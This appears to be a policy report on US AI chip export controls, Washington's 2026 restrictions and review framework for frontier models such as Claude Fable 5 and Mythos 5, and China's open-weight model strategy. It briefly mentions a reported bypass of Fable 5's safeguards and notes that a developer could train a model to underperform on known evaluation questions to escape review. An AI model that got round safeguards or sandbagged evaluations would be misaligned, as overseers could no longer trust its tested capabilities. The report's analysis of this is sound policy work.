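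The announcement left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore still needed a licence, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older regulations. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that it did. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the requirement had been in force continuously since November 2023, when the rules issued that October took effect. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration had "left the door open" in the year before the guidance, and that nobody knows how many chips went through. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

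### Sales resume and rentals come under control

Meanwhile, the administration reversed its policy on direct sales. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of stock it could not sell. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20.

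The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. License applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed are now reviewed case by case instead of being presumed denied. This change covers the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters have to certify that enough supply remains for American customers. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from Huawei.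 Opponents reply that the H200 provides computing power, which China is short of.

Chinese companies could also lawfully use chips they were barred from importing by renting access to them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one reported arrangement, in which a company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

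The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as aligning remote use with the limits on physical shipment. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence from anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips while knowing that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rental itself does not need a licence under the rule, but the rule does cover an operator that later switches chips from a Japanese customer to a Chinese one and passes the threshold.

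"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips for a business application or a modest experiment, but a training run on the scale of V3's would require a licence. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the question may end up in court.

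The same rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but it kept part of the tier system in a different form by restoring licence requirements for dozens of states outside the American alliance system. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain among these states. Citing the risk of diversion to China, the US government added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all formerly in Tier 2.

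Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Malaysians may get plenty of computing power this way, but foreign companies will tend to own it. For countries that want to build and govern AI as well as use it, the exemption could matter more than the licence requirement.

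### The defence bill

Congress wants to make some of these limits harder for a president to relax. The House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, includes three export-control bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with checking where exported chips are, and the Match Act with chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines.

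The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. On 9 December the new export controls were not yet law, but Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure. This time both parties backed the package, and lawmakers had just questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling into China.

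The Overwatch Act would change little at first, because the Commerce Department already refuses nearly all Blackwell sales to China. It would mainly prevent the president from reversing that policy by announcement, as happened with the H200. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so its sales could apparently still be approved case by case.

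### China's countermeasures

China's government supported domestic chipmaking long before 2022, but the controls made the project urgent. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI processors without ASML's most advanced machines. It prints the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them, up to 384 in one system that it introduced in 2025. This works, but it uses a great deal of electricity and depletes the supply of scarce chips faster.

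Beijing has at times refused American chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. In September the press reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The security worry may be real, since American lawmakers have proposed location checks for exported chips. The orders also gave Huawei and smaller Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

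China retaliates by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington restricted memory chip exports. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, car factories in several countries ran short of these materials.

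In October 2025 China went further and adopted the American technique of controlling goods made abroad. Its new rules required a licence for goods that foreign companies made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A Korean factory selling to a German customer could have needed Beijing's approval, much as TSMC needs Washington's. China suspended the October rules for a year after President Trump and President Xi met at the end of that month, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. When Congress took up its chip bills in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to China's mineral rules. Companies in third countries may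 now have to satisfy both systems.

### Have the controls slowed China?

China's shortage of computing power is the clearest evidence that the restrictions have had an effect. The country has received only about a tenth of the computing power added worldwide since 2022. Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. It currently produces less than 4% as much as Nvidia, and would need almost five years to catch up even if it doubled its production every year and Nvidia's stayed the same.

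China's share does not measure the effect of the controls, however, because nobody knows how many chips the country would have bought without them. Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones and would have bought fewer chips in any case. The estimate also counts chips by location, so processors that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count towards the rest of the world. The rental market is a more direct sign of demand that the rules had held back. Around the time of the November rule, Asian data centres began to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, according to The Business Times. A drop that small over a few weeks could have other causes.

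Timing also complicates the evidence. For a year after October 2022, Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s, which had the full processing power of Nvidia's best products. The controls became severe only after that, and the gap between Nvidia's chips for China and its best chips has widened with each generation. The H20 has about a fifteenth of the processing power of a B200. DeepSeek used chips that the first rule allowed, so its success is largely evidence of a loophole in that rule rather than proof that the controls failed.

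A November 2026 Business Times report, based on unnamed sources, suggests that delays are now appearing at two leading Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), in November, but the new rule could push it into 2027.

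Longer intervals between Chinese releases would widen the average gap with American models even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. Suppose that every Chinese release matches what American models could do three months earlier. With releases every six months, the gap grows from three months to nine before the next model appears, and averages six. With yearly releases, it grows to fifteen and averages nine.

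The Moonshot figure is a forecast for the worst case, in which all access ends. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and Washington may grant some licences. Z.ai's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Evidence for the opposite view also comes from Z.ai, which released GLM-5.4 in the week of the report. The model has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models about three or four times as large.

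The opposite view is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient and more independent. Jin and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for it. They counted how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models (made their own copies to work on) before and after major American policy decisions. Forks rose around those decisions by 0.143 per project per week among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited computing power. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them without retraining every weight.

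Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and several other things happened at the same time. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and set off a worldwide rush into language models. Copying a project takes one click, so forks are a better measure of interest than of progress. Efficiency was also improving outside China. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford HAI figures that Jin and colleagues cite. When Chinese researchers publish a method that saves computing power, American companies can apply it to many more chips. Scarcity may well have made Chinese developers more inventive without bringing them closer to the leaders.

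The argument about self-reliance is stronger for chips than for models. Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to choose a slower Huawei processor with less mature software. Now it may have no alternative, and its purchases help fund Huawei's next design. But Chinese officials have discouraged Nvidia's sales, which suggests they think those sales harm domestic chipmakers and that selling more American chips would slow Huawei down. This gives some support to the Trump administration's case for selling the H200, although it doesn't show whether delaying Huawei would be worth the computing power that China gained.

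The evidence suggests that the controls have limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models, because a company can still concentrate its scarce chips on one training run, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. The licence deadline of 17 February 2027 should provide a better test than most of the evidence so far, because access will change suddenly and two companies have already stated what they expect. But stronger defences against distillation will make it hard to tell how much of any delay is due to the chips.

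## Who decides which countries may use the strongest American models?

Denying a customer access to a closed model is much easier than stopping a shipment of chips. For years American companies decided for themselves which customers to refuse. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, and federal officials have since heavily influenced who gets the strongest models first. Foreign governments have had to negotiate for access with the companies, the US government, or both.

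### Limits the companies set themselves

Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Refusing to serve China was largely the companies' own choice, since American officials did not then treat using a chatbot as an export. Chinese rules on public chatbots would have made it hard for them to operate there anyway.

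A Chinese group can easily get around a ban by location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that route with an ownership test, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic's terms now exclude any organisation controlled by a company from a country it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. Majority ownership, direct or indirect, is enough. If a Beijing group owns 60% of a Singapore firm, the firm and its wholly owned branch in Germany both lose access. If the group owns only 40%, the firm passes the majority test, but Anthropic might still exclude it if the group controls it in some other way.

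Anthropic gave three reasons for banning China-controlled firms: Chinese law can force companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services, Chinese customers could build products for the military, and they could use distillation to improve competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the policy as the first of its kind announced by a major American AI company, and says it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Commerce Department had applied a similar test to chip buyers since 2023, but here a private company was choosing its customers partly for foreign policy reasons. Anthropic wrote that it wanted AI to serve "democratic interests".

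Under Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic decides who gets access. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It withheld the model from everyone else because the same ability helps attackers, and because no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

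Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays press reports that name 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are friendly with the United States, and only India is a developing country. Organisations elsewhere may still benefit. For example, a bank in Nairobi becomes safer when a Glasswing partner fixes software the bank runs, but the bank cannot use Mythos to check the code it wrote itself.

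### The June directive

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

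The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether their models are covered and give the government access to them. A covered model would go first to the government for up to 30 days, then to "trusted partners", organisations selected jointly by developers and officials, and then to the general public. A draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order has no provision on foreign customers or allied governments, and one clause rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models.

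A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He sent it after a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, so it covered, for example, a Korean student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

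Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in. A billing address shows where a customer lives but not their citizenship. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying this followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

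| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners waiting |

Anthropic made several promises to the government around the time the controls ended. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised to give officials earlier access to models that matter for national security and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious bypasses of safeguards quickly, show officials its intelligence on misuse before publishing it, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of older work. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick gave the commitments as the reason for lifting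 the restrictions. The commitments look more like the terms of a settlement than the result of a licence application.

The shutdown did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model in Glasswing. Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos confirmed that they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. But Anthropic told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that it would not get the access it had been promised. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body in the programme.

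The Next Web's article infers that access followed the export rule, with American firms admitted and a European agency excluded. Two named companies are weak evidence for a pattern among some 200 organisations, and Anthropic did not publish its criteria. Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so its wording did not oblige Anthropic to turn ENISA away if the agency was going to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have been cautious in case the order was read more broadly, since the penalties for misreading it were severe.

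### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product that had previously needed no licence.

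He relied on two legal authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this worry some factual basis. But the section could support a ban on Chinese or Russian users much more easily than a ban on a law office in Toronto, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department applied it worldwide. The government might reply that users would get around a ban limited to a few countries, much as they had used subsidiaries to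 get around Anthropic's own ban.

Export law may not even apply when a foreigner uses an American model. The law covers sending an item abroad and "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which it treats as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably count as an export, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code.

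As with rented chips, the department's past opinions support the narrower view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau declined to treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

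The government could get around this by arguing that distillation, which extracts a model's abilities through systematic questioning, makes access to a model a slow release of the technology inside it. Harvard Law Review's essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems legally sound, but it is weaker in practice if Chinese laboratories are already distilling Anthropic's models, as the company has often alleged.

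The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled product. This would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or products.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power over remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle whether it already exists. The bureau's November 2026 rule on rented chips also fits the narrower view of its power, since it requires a licence for supplying the chips but not for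 the rental. The bill is not among the three export-control bills in December's defence package.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other legislation allow. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from certain restrictions. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, so the case may well end without a ruling on whether a prompt is an export, and the government could then use the same theory again.

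### From one letter to regular approval

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. The company had planned to open them to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July, and OpenAI released the models to the public the next day.

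OpenAI lost only 13 days, and it needed no licence. But it had just watched the government take a competitor's best product off the market. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this made any later request hard to refuse. OpenAI's motive is hard to prove, but the timing supports the argument. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

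Officials also became involved in choosing the partners. Anthropic had selected the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed sources in reporting that both companies now needed the government's approval for their lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. Under the June order, companies and officials were expected to collaborate on these lists, but if the sources are right, officials can now veto the companies' choices.

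The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had reported the day before that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders while the government holds a model, and to determine which trusted partners get early access.

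The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that companies left out of the meetings did not know its contents, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. A few details came out through the companies that attended. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the framework excludes open models and encourages companies to share their covered closed models. A country that cannot get onto a partner list can therefore still download any models that American or Chinese developers choose to publish.

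### The security case and its critics

The administration's argument starts with what these models can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. If such a model were released to everyone at once, a foreign intelligence service and an American water utility could both use it to search the utility's software. The utility would need weeks to test and install repairs, while the attacker would need only one unrepaired flaw. Giving defenders the model first reduces that disadvantage. Letting the government test it before anyone else gives officials a chance to find weak safeguards before an attacker does.

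Speed is also part of the case, since Lutnick's letter came three days after the release of Fable 5 and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

Some of the administration's critics accept much of this but dispute the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a statute and on technical evidence. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

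Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do everything the bypass had made possible with Fable 5. If so, the shutdown kept very little from a foreign attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. Anthropic also says that the government's own AI testing centre judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

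Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and rejected the idea of "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. Small developers cannot prepare for a review if they don't know its conditions.

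Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so escape review. But officials could publish the rest of the framework, including the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, the time limits and the means of appeal, without revealing any test questions. The Center for American Progress warns that without such rules, a president could give one political party's organisation early access before an election and deny it to the other's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

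Critics also suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, when the department designated it a supply chain risk, and according to Just Security, some observers connected that dispute to the administration's later treatment of the company. The delay of GPT-5.6 is evidence against a pure vendetta, since it shows that officials also worried about another company's model. But officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution after Fable 5 and only made a request of OpenAI, perhaps partly because Fable 5 was already in use and OpenAI had not yet launched its model.

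The word "voluntary" matters legally as well as politically. A separate Just Security analysis of the June order argued that the administration could not have imposed a compulsory permit without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A request avoids that obstacle because a company that agrees to it has little to challenge in court. The burden falls on users abroad, who have no part in the agreement.

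Restrictions meant to hold China back may also help it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that they could slow American innovation and make it easier for Chinese companies to sell their models abroad. Delays of two or three weeks probably do little to slow research. They may matter more to foreign customers choosing a supplier, who have now seen an American model become unavailable overnight for reasons unrelated to them.

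### Allies and the British tests

On 17 June, five days after the directive, Trump met the other G7 leaders in Évian, France, along with representatives of several partner countries and the heads of AI companies. He spoke with Altman there. The meeting did not lead to an exemption for allied countries that month. The first easing came nine days after the meeting and applied to organisations in the United States.

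The European Union reacted mildly in public. In early July Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI cybersecurity model. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, which quotes him, reports that an EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The week before, while still waiting for permission to use Mythos, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware.

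The United Arab Emirates asked for a role in setting the terms. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process, rather than have controls imposed on them, so that countries apply similar standards. Trump blamed Europe for the imbalance, saying that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way "entrepreneurially". According to Axios, the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, which gives allies a reason to look for alternatives.

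Britain had more to lose than most allies because it already had an arrangement for testing new models before their release. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, checks them for dangerous abilities, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

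The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Washington's request may not fully explain the limited access, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

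The White House had a reasonable argument for reviewing models first. An unreleased model is valuable, and every additional laboratory that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. But asking to review a model first is different from asking companies to withhold it from an ally's experts, who might find a danger that the American reviewers miss. The British institute cannot block a release in the United States, so its tests did not threaten American control. They gave Britain, and indirectly other countries, some independent knowledge of systems that their hospitals and banks would soon be using.

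The administration dropped the request within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration's wishes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer line on international work on AI safety. Britain had lost and regained its access through informal decisions in Washington that no treaty or statute required. Two days after the Telegraph's report, the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several things outsiders could not tell about it, including whether it lets companies share their models with foreign governments at all.

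## Why do Chinese developers publish their models, and will they continue?

A company that cannot get the newest American models can still download an open-weight model, and most of the strongest ones come from China. Whether this alternative lasts depends on a few Chinese developers and on the Chinese government, which has begun to write export rules for AI. The best-known Chinese open-weight models belong to four families.

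| Family | Developer | Examples with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, a start-up | R1 (January 2025), V4 (2026) |
| Qwen | Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company | Qwen 2.5 (2024), Qwen 3.8-Max (2026) |
| Kimi | Moonshot, a start-up | K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| GLM | Z.ai, a start-up formerly called Zhipu | GLM-5.2 (2026) |

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

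Chinese companies were publishing models before DeepSeek became famous. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they won users abroad with models that were weaker than the best American ones but more open, according to ChinaTalk's newsletter article *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. In 2024 Alibaba released more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was good enough to compete with the leading American models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, China's leaders seemed surprised by this success and were newly confident afterwards.

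Other developers copied the strategy. Moonshot and Z.ai, which had mixed open and closed releases, became more open. By late 2025, Chinese models held nearly all the top places among open-weight models. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a popular ranking for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that visitors see). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) calls this a first for a Chinese model.

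K3 led in one skill. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that an American and British government analysis found recent top Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for the next version, K3.1 Pro, released it in October, and made the weights public on 4 November.

### What the companies gain

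Few foreign customers would have paid for a closed model from an unknown Chinese company when a better American one was available, so Chinese developers gave up little foreign revenue by publishing their expensive models. An open model is easier to try, because a customer's engineers can run it on the company's own machines without sending data to China. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, adds that DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups how open release can attract investors and staff.

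Publishing also helps developers cope with the chip shortage. A start-up with few chips has trouble training its next model while serving millions of customers. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips or on those of a hosting company.

If this motive matters, companies with large clouds of their own should publish less, and to some extent they do. Tencent and Baidu sell their flagship models as closed services. Webster thinks Alibaba's cloud business is the most likely reason it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, since the company has the machines to serve customers and wants to sell them other services. But Alibaba published its best models for years, and Z.ai, which has no large cloud, has kept at least one model closed.

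Another proposed motive is to undermine the revenue of American laboratories (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*). When several firms can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The paper also cites low training costs as a reason for China's strategy. Chinese developers achieve these through efficient designs and distillation.

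Chinese models do put pressure on American prices, but this is weak evidence of intent, because a company that only wanted customers would also cut its prices. The same competition takes revenue from the Chinese developers. Moonshot now asks outside companies that host its models for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. Both apparently want their open models to bring in money as well as attention.

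Developers may also hope that outsiders will improve their models for free. Jin and colleagues compared scores for 189 official releases of American and Chinese open-weight models with scores for 1,792 versions adapted by other people. Among models of similar size, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, and the advantage was largest for small models.

This comparison somewhat favors the adapters, because the best of several hundred attempts will score well partly by luck, and anyone can tune a model for a test whose contents are public. The scores also end in March 2025. Few outsiders have the chips to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3, so free improvements are probably a better reason to publish small models than large ones.

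### What Beijing gains

The government shares some of these interests and has others. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while cheap, open American models are scarce. Webster mentions goodwill towards China and extra business for its cloud companies. Chinese officials may also enjoy seeing cheap Chinese models threaten American companies' business after years of US chip controls.

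Open models are also useful within China. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei can all tune their processors for a model that thousands of firms already run. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, stresses manufacturing. Cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data that developers can use to improve the next models. American chip controls are badly suited to stopping this because they mainly target the training of frontier models.

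The Chinese government has encouraged open source for at least a decade. Jin and colleagues trace the policy from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 to the "AI Plus" plan of 2025, which called for a "thriving open-source ecosystem". Observers disagree about how much money the government has provided. According to ChinaTalk, the state has spent heavily on chips but has only begun to support the laboratories that build models. Foreign investors have not filled the gap. Gulf investors, for example, put about $100 million into Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

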